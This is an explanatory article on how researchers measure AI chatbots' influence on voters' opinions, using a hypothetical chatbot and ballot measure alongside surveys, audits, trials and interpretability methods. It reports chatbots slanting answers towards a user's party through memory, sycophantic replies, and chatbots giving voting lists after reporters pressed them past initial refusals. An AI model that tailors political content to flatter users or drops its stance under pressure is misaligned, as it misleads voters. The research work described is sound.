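| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 5,273 US adults | Are using chatbots to find information related to the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | 5,153 US adults | Get news from chatbots often or sometimes | 9% |
| Change Research, May 2026 | 1,892 registered voters | Are very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
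| NCoC and Carter Center | US adults | Have used AI for election-related information | 40% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 56% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what each question counts as use. In Pew's 2025 survey, another 16% said they got news from chatbots "rarely", so including them raises the figure from 9% to 25%. A British survey shows a similar effect. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK's July 2024 election. When respondents listed their sources of political information, 9% included chatbots. When chatbot users said what they had used chatbots for, 32% of them, or 13% of all eligible voters, included political research. The 40% figure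 is harder to interpret because Princeton CITP quotes it without the wording of the question.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Pew Research Center (2026) notes in a report on Americans and AI that before 2026 it asked about chatbot use only if people had heard at least a little about chatbots, and that it asked whether they had *ever* used one.

Exposure through search engines may be much wider. Princeton CITP cites a figure that 65% of Americans encounter AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes. That figure covers searches on any subject, so it doesn't show how many people read a summary about an election. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, but caucusai notes that nobody knows how many political searches bring up a summary.

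Surveys can also show who is asking and why. Among the 8% in Pew's October survey, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote. In the Change Research poll, voters who were undecided about Congress were less likely to plan on using a chatbot (9%) than those who had picked a party (15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters). If Measure 12 is similar, Tern reached relatively few of the voters who were easiest to persuade. But no survey of this kind records what the chatbot answered, and few people could repeat an answer accurately weeks later.

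### Sending questions through a programming interface

Researchers can find out what a chatbot answers by asking it themselves. The cheapest way is through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions directly to the model and store the replies. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions, each in 22 versions, and sent them to 12 models, three of which they had equipped with web search. They collected more than 16 million responses, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025).

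Most of the models had no internet access, so campaign news couldn't have changed their answers. But the answers did change, and on some dates they shifted abruptly and stayed shifted. The shift in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October coincided with a new version of the model. Another shift, on 3 September, affected several Claude and GPT models at once, and Cen and colleagues could not explain it. Those models come from rival companies, and the researchers had used a fixed version of at least some of the Claude models, so I would not rule out a change in the researchers' own software. The answers also fluctuated from day to day, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice.

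The shifts were mostly mild. When asked to predict the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first explained that this was impossible, and later apologised before explaining. Cen and colleagues detected such shifts by converting each answer to a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning and measuring how far the numbers moved. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, point out that this distance doesn't distinguish changes in wording from changes in substance. A jump on the chart therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the slant changed.

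A test of Tern in July is weak evidence of what voters read in October. Investigators also cannot count on repeating the test later, because the developer may have replaced the version voters used. Someone has to record the answers during the campaign, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of API tests. Most people use the finished chatbot, whose extra training, instructions and safeguards can make it behave differently from the model behind the API. The team had wanted to test the chatbots, but the companies limited how many questions an account could send, and past chats would have influenced later answers unless the team opened new accounts every day.

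This difference led to a dispute in October 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, had put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR reports that IFPG found wrong or outdated information in one in three of Claude's answers about how to vote and one in ten of ChatGPT's. A spokesperson for Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found similar results.

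Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, but the company gave NPR no figure for how much the safeguards would have changed the error rate. IFPG's comparison addresses that point, but it was an internal study, so outsiders can't check how many questions it covered. Sending the same questions by both routes on the same day and publishing the answers would show how much the error rates differ for those questions.

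Even when testers use the finished product, the result depends on how long they keep asking. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, so a test with one question per conversation would have recorded only refusals. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini gave them one.

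### Asking through people's own accounts

The Princeton researchers avoided the API in their two audits. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the 160 participants in the first audit installed a browser extension that put questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts and recorded the replies. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the administration's record or local campaign news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not tell ChatGPT.

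The researchers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so they could subtract the ordinary variation between answers. Suppose they ran the same audit on Tern and rated every answer from −3 (favours No) to +3 (favours Yes). If answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.7 points on average, but two answers with the same setting already differed by 0.6, memory would account for only 0.1 points.

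In the real audit, Princeton CITP found that switching memory on or off changed an answer's slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than asking again did, a 20% increase over the ordinary variation between repeated answers. The effect was largest for questions about local campaign news, at 0.24 standard deviations. Answers to those questions differed by at least one point on the seven-point scale 38% of the time when only one used memory, compared with 24% when both had the same setting.

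On average, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, a direction the 0.12 doesn't show. But an answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. One slanted answer in Maria's account would therefore be poor evidence that memory had slanted it.

The slant seemed to come from emphasis rather than endorsements, which ChatGPT gave too rarely before the election to account for it. The political lean of the cited sources and the tone towards each candidate changed little. Turning memory on for Democratic users reduced how often ChatGPT named the Republican candidate first, from 56% of answers to 48%.

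In the follow-up audit a week after the election, with 167 users, ChatGPT recommended candidates more often, wrote less and used different sources. Princeton CITP (2026) reports that the average answer shrank from 731 words to 631, and that the share of answers citing Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, fell from 38% to 10%. Voting advice became more slanted, moving from 0.60 to 0.76 points away from neutral, while answers as a whole moved slightly closer to neutral. Anyone who audited ChatGPT only in mid-November would have misjudged the advice it gave voters before the election.

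Memory had about the same effect as before. It added 0.16 standard deviations to ordinary variation, and the pull towards the user's party was 0.08. That pull narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), which the earlier 0.10 met. But the difference between 0.08 and 0.10 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it isn't evidence that the pull weakened.

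Both sets of results are preliminary. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, judged the slant of the answers without knowing which ones had used memory. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far towards the Democrats, the error cancels out when researchers compare memory on with memory off, but it still distorts claims about ChatGPT's overall lean. On a set of news questions that the team asked in both audits, the average rating was close to −0.9, on the Democratic side. That lean could come from the answers, the judges or both.

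Human raters can help separate these. Emmenegger and colleagues build on a kind of correction in which people rate a small random sample of the answers, and researchers use the average gap between human and AI ratings to adjust the AI's average for the full set. If AI judges gave 10,000 of Tern's answers an average of +0.3, and people rated a random 300 of them 0.2 points lower on average than the judges had, the corrected average would be +0.1. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the gap well, which is expensive when there are many kinds of question. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use human ratings from related questions to make the estimates more precise.

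The audits also measure only part of personalisation, because even with memory off, the model can often see the user's full name, rough location and usage data. Participants sent questions written by the researchers, so the audits show what these 160 people would have been told if they had asked those questions. They don't show how many participants had asked anything similar, or in what words. When participants in the first audit asked ChatGPT what it knew about them, it reported past conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of them.

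### Reading real conversations

Chat logs record what people asked in their own words. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Political messages appeared in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, whose users had consented to the release of their ChatGPT conversations, and in 3.9% of those from a website for comparing models. They appeared in 18.7% of conversations in ShareChat, which users had made public through share links. People presumably share the conversations they find interesting. Nobody knows how closely any of these groups' habits match those of ordinary voters.

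Even very large collections contain little about any one vote. Elections and voting made up 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about 5,000 of the 3.2 million conversations in the collection, and these came from all over the world over more than two years. There may well be none about a fuel tax in one state. Zu also classified only what users wrote, so his results describe what people wanted from chatbots but not what the chatbots told them.

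The company that runs a chatbot is in a much better position, because its logs can show the question, the answer, the date and the model version together. OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. Zu cites OpenAI's published study of its own users, which classified 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Those categories are too broad to show how many users asked about an election. To learn more, outsiders need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access. The logs would still not show what Maria believed before she asked, or whether she read Tern's answer aloud at dinner.

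### What the chatbot replaced

A complete record of exposure also leaves out what voters would have read if they hadn't asked Tern. After their survey, Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran trials to test how much this matters. In the first, 1,147 people researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). The researchers randomly assigned them to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine. Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four issues.

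After researching an issue, people believed more true statements and fewer false ones about it, and whether they used a chatbot or a search engine made almost no difference. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

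Researching the issues also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 on the same scale. The chatbot and search groups moved by about the same amount, so the shift seems to come from reading about the issues by either method. If the researchers had compared the chatbot group only with people who did no research, they could have reported that chatbots push people to the left.

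In two US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found a clearer advantage for a chatbot in a trial on California's November 2024 ballot measures. They randomly gave voters either an ordinary digital voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. BallotBot's users were better at answering in-depth questions. Since both groups had official information, the advantage probably came from being able to ask questions about it.

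So Tern could have had a large effect on voters who would otherwise have read nothing about Measure 12, and almost none on those who would have searched the web and found similar material. The British result may not apply to Tern, though. The trials involved short sessions in one country, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) cautions that models' behaviour changes with each new release. Search engines also now put AI summaries above their results, so voters in both groups of a new trial might read AI-written text. A small difference between the groups would then not show that AI had little effect on either.

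## Estimating the effect on a whole population

Suppose investigators have established that 15% of the state's voters asked Tern about Measure 12, and that its answers changed some of those voters' views. Tern is accused of raising statewide support by two points. Researchers can estimate a statewide effect by scaling up from trials and surveys, or look for it in polls and other records of public opinion. Scaling up assumes that people behave outside the trial as they did inside it. Using polls avoids that assumption, but polls also reflect the effects of other events in the same weeks.

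### How large a shift to expect

The simplest estimate multiplies the share of voters who read Tern's answers, the distance an answer moves each reader, and the fraction of that movement that survives until the vote. In one poll, 15% of voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and we use that figure as the share of readers. We take the other two values from the US presidential trial, where the immediate effect was 3.9 points on a 100-point scale and one third of it survived. Average opinion in the state would then move by 0.15 × 3.9 × 1/3, or about 0.2 points.

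These inputs are only illustrative, and the 3.9 points came from a chatbot with instructions to persuade.

To see whether two polls could detect such a shift, assume that voters' ratings of the measure have a standard deviation of 30 points. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift that really happened. The number of respondents each poll needs is then

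n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 0.195² ≈ 370,000.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula squares the shift, detecting a shift half as large requires four times the sample.

| Voters who read an answer | Immediate effect (points) | Fraction surviving | Shift in state average (points) | Respondents needed in each poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9 | one third | 0.20 | 370,000 |
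| 8% | 3.9 | one third | 0.10 | 1.3 million |
| 40% | 3.9 | one third | 0.52 | 52,000 |
| 15% | 10 | one third | 0.50 | 57,000 |
| 40% | 10 | all | 4.0 | 880 |
| 15% | 0.5 | one third | 0.025 | 23 million |

Ordinary polls could detect only the shift in the fifth row, which combines the highest survey estimate of chatbot use with the largest effects from the election trials and no fading. In the last row, which is based on an ordinary answer moving its reader by half a point, detecting the shift would take more than 19 million respondents.

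A shift too small for polls to detect may still decide a vote. Suppose 15% of voters read Tern's answers, 4% of those readers switch from No to Yes, and a third of those who switch don't switch back. That is 0.2% of the electorate, or 6,000 people in a state with three million voters. Each switch removes a No vote and adds a Yes vote, so the margin moves by 0.4 points. If the measure passed by 0.3 points, Tern would have decided the result, although two polls would have needed about 980,000 respondents each to show the change.

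The same arithmetic counts against Tern's accusers, because 0.2 points is a tenth of what they claim.

Pollsters, like researchers running a trial, need a smaller sample if they interview the same people twice. If the correlation between a person's two ratings is 0.9, the required sample falls from 370,000 to 37,000. It falls further, to about 6,600, if they compare the change among Tern's users with the change among everyone else, because they are then looking for 1.3 points in one group rather than 0.2 points across the whole state. But nobody assigned people to use Tern at random, and people who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure may have been about to change their minds anyway.

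### Who asks, and whom they talk to

Researchers decide who talks to which chatbot in a trial, whereas people otherwise choose for themselves. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that the voters who consult chatbots about politics are also the most likely to be swayed. If so, a trial on a cross-section of voters understates the effect on actual users. But undecided voters in the Change Research poll were less likely than partisans to plan on asking a chatbot, which suggests the opposite.

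The more an answer's effect varies between groups of voters, the more it matters whether a trial's participants resemble the people who ask Tern. Suppose an answer moves undecided voters by 8 points and everyone else by 2, and 20% of the electorate is undecided. A trial on a cross-section of the electorate would find an average effect of 3.2 points. The average effect on the people who ask Tern would be 2.6 points if 10% of them were undecided and 4.4 points if 40% were.

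People also choose between chatbots, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports that this choice significantly affects the ideological framing of answers to everyday political questions. If supporters of Measure 12 prefer Tern and opponents prefer a rival that leans the other way, both chatbots could shift their own users' beliefs without changing the state average. A model's average lean can also differ from its lean on one topic, so a score showing that Tern is generally left of centre would be a poor substitute for rating its answers about fuel taxes.

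Some political conversations offer little opportunity for persuasion. Zu found that people sought information, drafted text, processed documents or got help with institutions far more often than they argued, persuaded or organised. A voter who has Tern draft a letter to the county about a broken bus shelter might tell a pollster that she uses a chatbot for politics, even though she has never read anything about the measure.

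Voters who never open Tern can still hear its arguments from people who do. Suppose users move by 1.3 points, and conversations with them move everyone else by 0.1. Users are 15% of the electorate and non-users are 85%, so the state average moves by 0.28 points. Researchers who compared the two groups would see a gap of only 1.2 points. If they multiplied that gap by the users' 15% share, they would get 0.18 and miss more than a third of the total. Friends could also argue back, which would shrink the effect on users.

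*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show why a chatbot's position in a social network might matter. In the simulation, a noisy voter model, people repeatedly copy someone they are connected to and occasionally choose at random. The researchers gave one source in the network a fixed preference. When that source was a hub with many connections, its preference spread much further than that of a randomly placed person with an equally fixed preference, and it reached people who had no direct contact with the hub. The simulation illustrates how this spillover works, but it doesn't estimate how much any real chatbot causes.

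Researchers can measure spillover by randomising whole towns. If they encourage voters to use Tern in 50 towns and not in 50 others, the effect they measure includes the influence of conversations between neighbours. The estimate is less precise, however, because opinions within a town tend to move together, so 100 towns of 1,000 people give much less information than 100,000 unrelated voters.

### When a release reaches everyone at once

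Developers often release a new version to all users within days, which leaves nobody to serve as a comparison group. Comparing polls taken before and after the release would then mix its effect with the effects of everything else that happened in between.

A difference-in-differences comparison is meant to subtract the effect of other events. Suppose a new version of Tern appears on 1 October, and support for Measure 12 rises from 49% to 51% over the month. In a neighbouring state with a similar measure but no access to Tern, support rises from 46% to 47.5%. The estimated effect is 2 minus 1.5, or half a percentage point. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that support would have risen equally in both states without Tern, even if it started at different levels. If a popular governor endorsed the measure in only one state, the estimate includes the effect of the endorsement.

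When a release reaches every state, researchers sometimes use the same months of an earlier year as the comparison instead of a neighbouring state. This assumes that, without the release, both years would have followed the same seasonal pattern.

### ChatGPT's launch and polarisation on Reddit

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It uses 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 users of r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. For each user, it compares the change from autumn (September to November) to winter (December to February) around the launch with the change between the same months a year earlier.

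The researchers scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to speeches in the US Congress in 2021. In those speeches, for example, Democrats used "gun violence" more often and Republicans used "gas prices" more often. The researchers then labelled commenters as liberal, neutral or conservative according to the average slant of what each posted between 1 June and 1 December 2021.

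Wang and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's launch moved the slant of liberal authors' comments by −0.0030 and that of conservative authors' comments by +0.0026. They conclude that ChatGPT intensified polarisation, and describe the shift as large enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The shift is also less than a tenth of the standard deviation of comment slant, which is 0.035. Such a small shift can change a comment's rank that much because so many comments score very close to zero.

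The estimate is a difference between two changes, so its meaning depends on which of them was large. Adding up the published coefficients gives the average slant in each period relative to autumn 2021:

| Authors | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23, after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

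In the year of the launch, liberal authors moved by −0.0001 and conservative authors by −0.0003. For conservatives, this is a slight move towards the centre. Nearly all of the reported polarisation comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved towards the centre by 0.0029. The design assumes that they would have done so again in 2022 without ChatGPT, so it counts the fact that they barely moved as an effect of ChatGPT.

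A likelier explanation for the drift in 2021 is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to average when measured again. The labels depended on a handful of phrases. At least half of the comments in the sample have a slant of exactly zero, so an author who complained about gas prices once in October 2021 and otherwise used no partisan phrases would count as conservative. That author's later comments would probably look more neutral, even if their politics never changed. All of autumn 2021 lies inside the period Wang and colleagues used to assign the labels, so authors look artificially partisan that autumn and less so as soon as it ends. Both periods around the launch came much later, after this drop had already happened.

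Wang and colleagues do not mention regression to the mean, so this explanation is an inference from their published figures. Several of their checks support it.

One check moves the supposed launch date back a year, to November 2021. Since nothing was launched then, a sound design should give estimates near zero. Instead, the estimates are +0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives, about as large as the main result and in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that there was no trend towards polarisation before ChatGPT. But the coefficients also imply almost no drift towards the centre in the winter of 2020–21, which is hard to reconcile with a seasonal pattern. That winter may not have been typical, though, because it followed a presidential election and included the attack on the US Capitol.

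A second check uses the end of May as the cutoff, which is when the labelling period began in 2021. After that date in 2021, liberal authors' comments became more liberal by 0.0033 and conservative authors' comments became more conservative by 0.0018. In 2022, when no labelling period began, the changes were 0.0003 and 0.0002, both towards the centre. So authors appear to become more partisan when the labelling period starts and to moderate when it ends, as they would if the labels created the pattern. Wang and colleagues also used the date of the midterm election, 8 November, as a cutoff and found only small shifts, both in the liberal direction. That test could not have revealed the problem, because the 2021 dates on both sides of the cutoff fall inside the labelling period.

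Regression to the mean should be strongest among authors with the most extreme initial scores. Wang and colleagues' estimates are about 20 times larger for the most extreme third of authors on each side than for the most centrist third. Regression to the mean should also be stronger among authors who posted little, because an average of three comments is much noisier than an average of three hundred. The estimates for less active authors are nearly four times those for active ones.

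Wang and colleagues explain this last result differently. They argue that less active authors relied more on ChatGPT, citing the fact that these authors' comments became longer and more predictable relative to the change a year earlier. These relative changes also come mostly from the comparison year. Less active liberal authors' comments became 3.2 words shorter in the winter of 2021–22 and 0.2 words shorter in the winter after the launch, so they didn't become longer when ChatGPT arrived. A longer comment has more chances to contain a partisan phrase, so authors would be more likely to be labeled partisan when they happened to be writing at length.

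A separate weakness in the study's evidence on mechanism is that its AI detector may have picked out a style of writing that people already used. Wang and colleagues found that replies they classified as AI-assisted leaned towards the view of the post above them, which they attribute to sycophancy. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and counted the 30% of comments it rated least human as AI-assisted. The detector gave half of the comments a probability below 17% of being human, although three of the four periods in the sample came before ChatGPT existed.

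Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the polarisation they found is relative to 2021 and isn't an absolute divergence, and that their results concern what people posted rather than what they believed. Someone with the data could test the objection about labels by labelling authors based on comments from before September 2020 and rerunning the analysis. If the effect remains, regression to the mean can't explain it.

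The study's other main finding, that comments became less hostile, doesn't depend on a drift in the comparison year. Hostility fell by about 0.004 after the launch, compared with 0.0002 a year earlier. But the midterm campaign had ended three weeks before the launch, and political arguments may have cooled after the vote. Comparing the two years can't remove any such effect, because the comparison year had no midterm election.

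### Words that ChatGPT favoured

Yakura and colleagues make a much stronger case that ChatGPT changed what people say, although the change is in vocabulary, not opinion. They asked OpenAI's models to polish texts people had written before ChatGPT existed, then measured which words the models added. "Delve" ranked first. When GPT-3.5-turbo revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained some form of the word rose about 380-fold.

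A rise in the use of "delve" in published writing would be weak evidence that people's own vocabulary had changed, since authors can paste in a chatbot's text without adopting its words. Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech. They used software to select podcast episodes with spontaneous conversation, which left 824,634 episodes up to April 2026, and calculated the share of each month's episodes that contained each word.

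They had no second world in which ChatGPT never launched, so they built a substitute from other words, a method known as synthetic control. For "delve", the steps were:

1. Exclude words close to "delve" in meaning, which might rise or fall because of it, and words that GPT models noticeably overuse or avoid.
2. From the remaining words, pick the 100 whose use over the six years before the launch most resembled that of "delve".
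3. Find the weighted average of those words that best reproduces the use of "delve" before the launch.
4. Follow the same weighted average after the launch, and treat the gap between it and the real word as ChatGPT's effect.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its synthetic version between 13 and 18 months after the launch (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure on each of the 100 comparison words as though ChatGPT had favoured it, and none departed from its synthetic version as sharply as "delve". The gap was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business, while sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

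The pattern extended to other words, which makes a chance change in fashion a less likely explanation. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic versions, and the increase was statistically credible for 13. The more strongly the models favoured a word, the faster its use tended to grow. The timing also fits the launch, because use of the favoured words showed almost no acceleration when the researchers tested 28 earlier dates as though each were the launch date.

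An experiment with 496 people then tested whether talking to a chatbot can produce this kind of change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, which is another reason to distrust people's accounts of what influenced them.

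The podcast estimate includes spillover, because a speaker may have picked up "delve" from a colleague who got it from ChatGPT. The estimate also depends on ChatGPT not affecting the comparison words, which Yakura and colleagues call the binding assumption of their design. They can't guarantee this, because ChatGPT might influence all language. They argue that even if it did affect the comparison words, there would still be a difference between words it favours and words it neither favours nor avoids.

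Use of "delve" later began to fall, around the time OpenAI gave free users a newer model and the word became widely known as a sign of AI writing. Over the last six months of data, use was 15% below its synthetic version in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all topics. When revising abstracts, GPT-5 uses "delve" less often than people do. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people also began to avoid the word so they wouldn't sound like a machine. People might similarly back away from an opinion that became known as "what the chatbots say", and a study that ended early would miss the reversal.

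Changes in belief are usually harder to trace to AI than changes in vocabulary. Little besides the spread of AI text would make podcasters suddenly use "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" more often, but a voter could come to support a fuel tax because of an advertisement, a traffic jam or a conversation with a cousin. It is also hard to find comparison opinions for a synthetic control, because the opinions similar enough to support for Measure 12 to track it, such as views on public transport, are ones that Tern would probably change too.

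A distinctive error could help trace a belief to an AI system. Suppose Tern wrongly told voters that the tax would cost the average household $212 a year, and no campaign, newspaper or government document had ever printed that figure. If voters began to repeat the figure in interviews, it almost certainly came from Tern, directly or through other people. Investigators would still have to show that it affected anyone's vote.

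Even with a marker, it is becoming harder to tell which chatbot was responsible, because several companies' models now share the market. For about 18 months after the launch, millions of people used a single dominant model with unusual habits, which Yakura and colleagues describe as a rare opportunity for measurement.

### Whether opinions are becoming more alike

A chatbot could change public opinion without moving the average. If 15% of voters each moved a tenth of the way towards the middle on Measure 12, average support might stay at 50 while the standard deviation fell from 30 to about 29.6. That change is too small for an ordinary poll to detect, but it would matter if it accumulated over many issues and years.

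The available evidence of narrowing is about writing style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the variety in the complexity of online writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT launched, and that higher use of language models predicted further declines. It also found that AI involvement made people's writing styles more alike while preserving their meaning. So researchers can't infer from more uniform prose that opinions have become more uniform too. For example, opponents and supporters of a fuel tax might use the same chatbot to tidy their letters to a newspaper, and the letters could sound alike even though the writers still disagree.

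### Outages, bans and staggered launches

Other interruptions could provide better comparison groups than a worldwide launch. If Tern failed for a day during the last week of the campaign, researchers could compare voters who would have asked it that day with those who asked the day before. This comparison is attractive because the failure would have nothing to do with the campaign, but the effect would be hard to detect. If 2% of voters would have asked that day, and each would have moved by 3.9 points, the outage would lower average support by only 0.08 points, and by even less once many of those voters asked the next day or used another chatbot.

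A ban lasts longer and affects more people. It is also a political event that people argue about, and a government may impose it when opinion is already changing. Some users would get around it, and they might be the most politically engaged. Researchers would need to compare the region with a similar one that had no ban, and show that opinion in the two regions had moved in parallel beforehand.

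The cleanest test would be a staggered launch in which the developer randomly picks which users get the new version first. Suppose Tern's developer did this with a differently trained version and interviewed users before and after. To detect a half-point difference between the versions, it would need about 11,000 users in each group, again assuming a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.9 between interviews. The experiment would use real users asking their own questions to test the accusation's claim about training. Randomly choosing counties instead of individual users would also capture what users pass on to their neighbours, but it would require many counties.

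If the developer instead releases the version first where it expects the most demand, the order of release could reflect local politics. Researchers would then have to assume parallel paths again.

### Following people for months

A long trial could measure how repeated everyday use affects opinion, which can't be learned from a single conversation or a launch date. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes such a trial but reports no results. For six months, 600 to 900 adults would have no access to a designated chatbot, free use of it, or use of the same chatbot instructed to present several perspectives. Researchers would ask for their views on eight to ten policy areas at the start, after three months and at the end. Comparing the two chatbot groups would show whether the instruction changes the effect.

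The proposed trial would have 200 to 300 people in each group. On the assumptions used above, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 to 4 points. That is similar to the immediate effect of a chatbot trying to persuade US voters, so the trial would probably miss a smaller effect from ordinary use. According to the proposal, people in the control group may also use other AI tools, and people given the chatbot may not use it much. If half the control group used a similar chatbot as often as the treated groups did, the measurable difference would halve, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

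In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued for a political position with an AI partner or worked alone. Arguing for their own side seemed to soften their attitudes to opponents immediately, while arguing for the other side seemed to have a delayed but more durable benefit. The researchers treat the delayed effect as exploratory because the group without AI was too small to give a reliable baseline over time. If larger trials confirmed it, multiplying the immediate effect by the fraction that lasts would be the wrong way to estimate some of AI's influence, because part of the effect would appear only after the first measurement.

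## Looking inside the model for the cause of an answer

Suppose Maria's saved conversation contains this sentence from Tern: "Measure 12 would fund 40 new bus routes with a modest rise in the fuel tax." Raters judge that the answer leans towards Yes, mostly because of the word "modest". A campaigner against the measure would have written "steep". If the developer gives interpretability researchers access to Tern's weights, they can run the same text through the model again and look for what made "modest" more likely than "steep".

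To track the model's lean, the researchers can use the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gives to "modest" and "steep" as the next word after "with a". If those probabilities are 60% and 10%, the lean score is about 1.8. A score of zero means only that the two words are equally likely, which might be misleading if the rise is modest. The score also misses any slant from what an answer leaves out, so the researchers would have to confirm their findings by generating a few hundred complete answers and asking people to rate them.

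### Reading slant with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for slant, the researchers could:

1. Write several hundred pairs of short texts about taxes and public services. One text in each pair favours public spending and the other opposes it, and the two match in topic and length.
2. Run every text through Tern and record the activations at one layer, which might be a list of 4,096 numbers.
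3. Average the lists for the favourable texts, average the lists for the opposed texts, and subtract: w = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋). The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. Score any new text by multiplying its activations by the matching numbers in w and adding up the products: s = h · w.
5. Check on unused texts how often a favourable one scores higher than an opposed one. Chance gives 50% and a perfect probe gives 100%. Researchers call this figure the AUROC and usually write it as a decimal.

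*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) uses paired left-wing and right-wing statements in this way. It also tries two other ways to find a direction, taking the main axis along which the pairs differ and training a classifier on labelled examples. It learns a separate direction for each political dimension, which matters for Tern because a general left–right direction could easily miss a lean on fuel taxes.

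Subtracting averages works well only if the model represents politics roughly linearly, so that moving further along one direction means a stronger lean. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites probing work by Kim and colleagues (2025) as evidence that political perspective corresponds to approximately linear directions.

If Tern's activations just before "modest" score high on the probe, that is only a correlation. The probe may, for example, have learned vocabulary, since texts in favour of spending mention "communities" more often. A useful check is to train a second classifier on the words alone and see how much worse it does. Even a probe that passes may detect something the model never uses. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that the output of one instruction-trained model tended to score on one side of a partisan axis, by 0.169 on average, although the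 text took no corresponding political stance, so a team relying on the probe alone would have reported a bias that readers never saw.

### Finding ingredients nobody thought to look for

Probes can find only what researchers have already thought of. Tern's "modest" might come from something unexpected, such as a habit of imitating cheerful official summaries. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates. It is a small network that rewrites the activations x as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

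z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)), x̂ = W₂z + b₃.

The W's and b's are numbers the network learns. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x̂. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each tends to specialise in one concept. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

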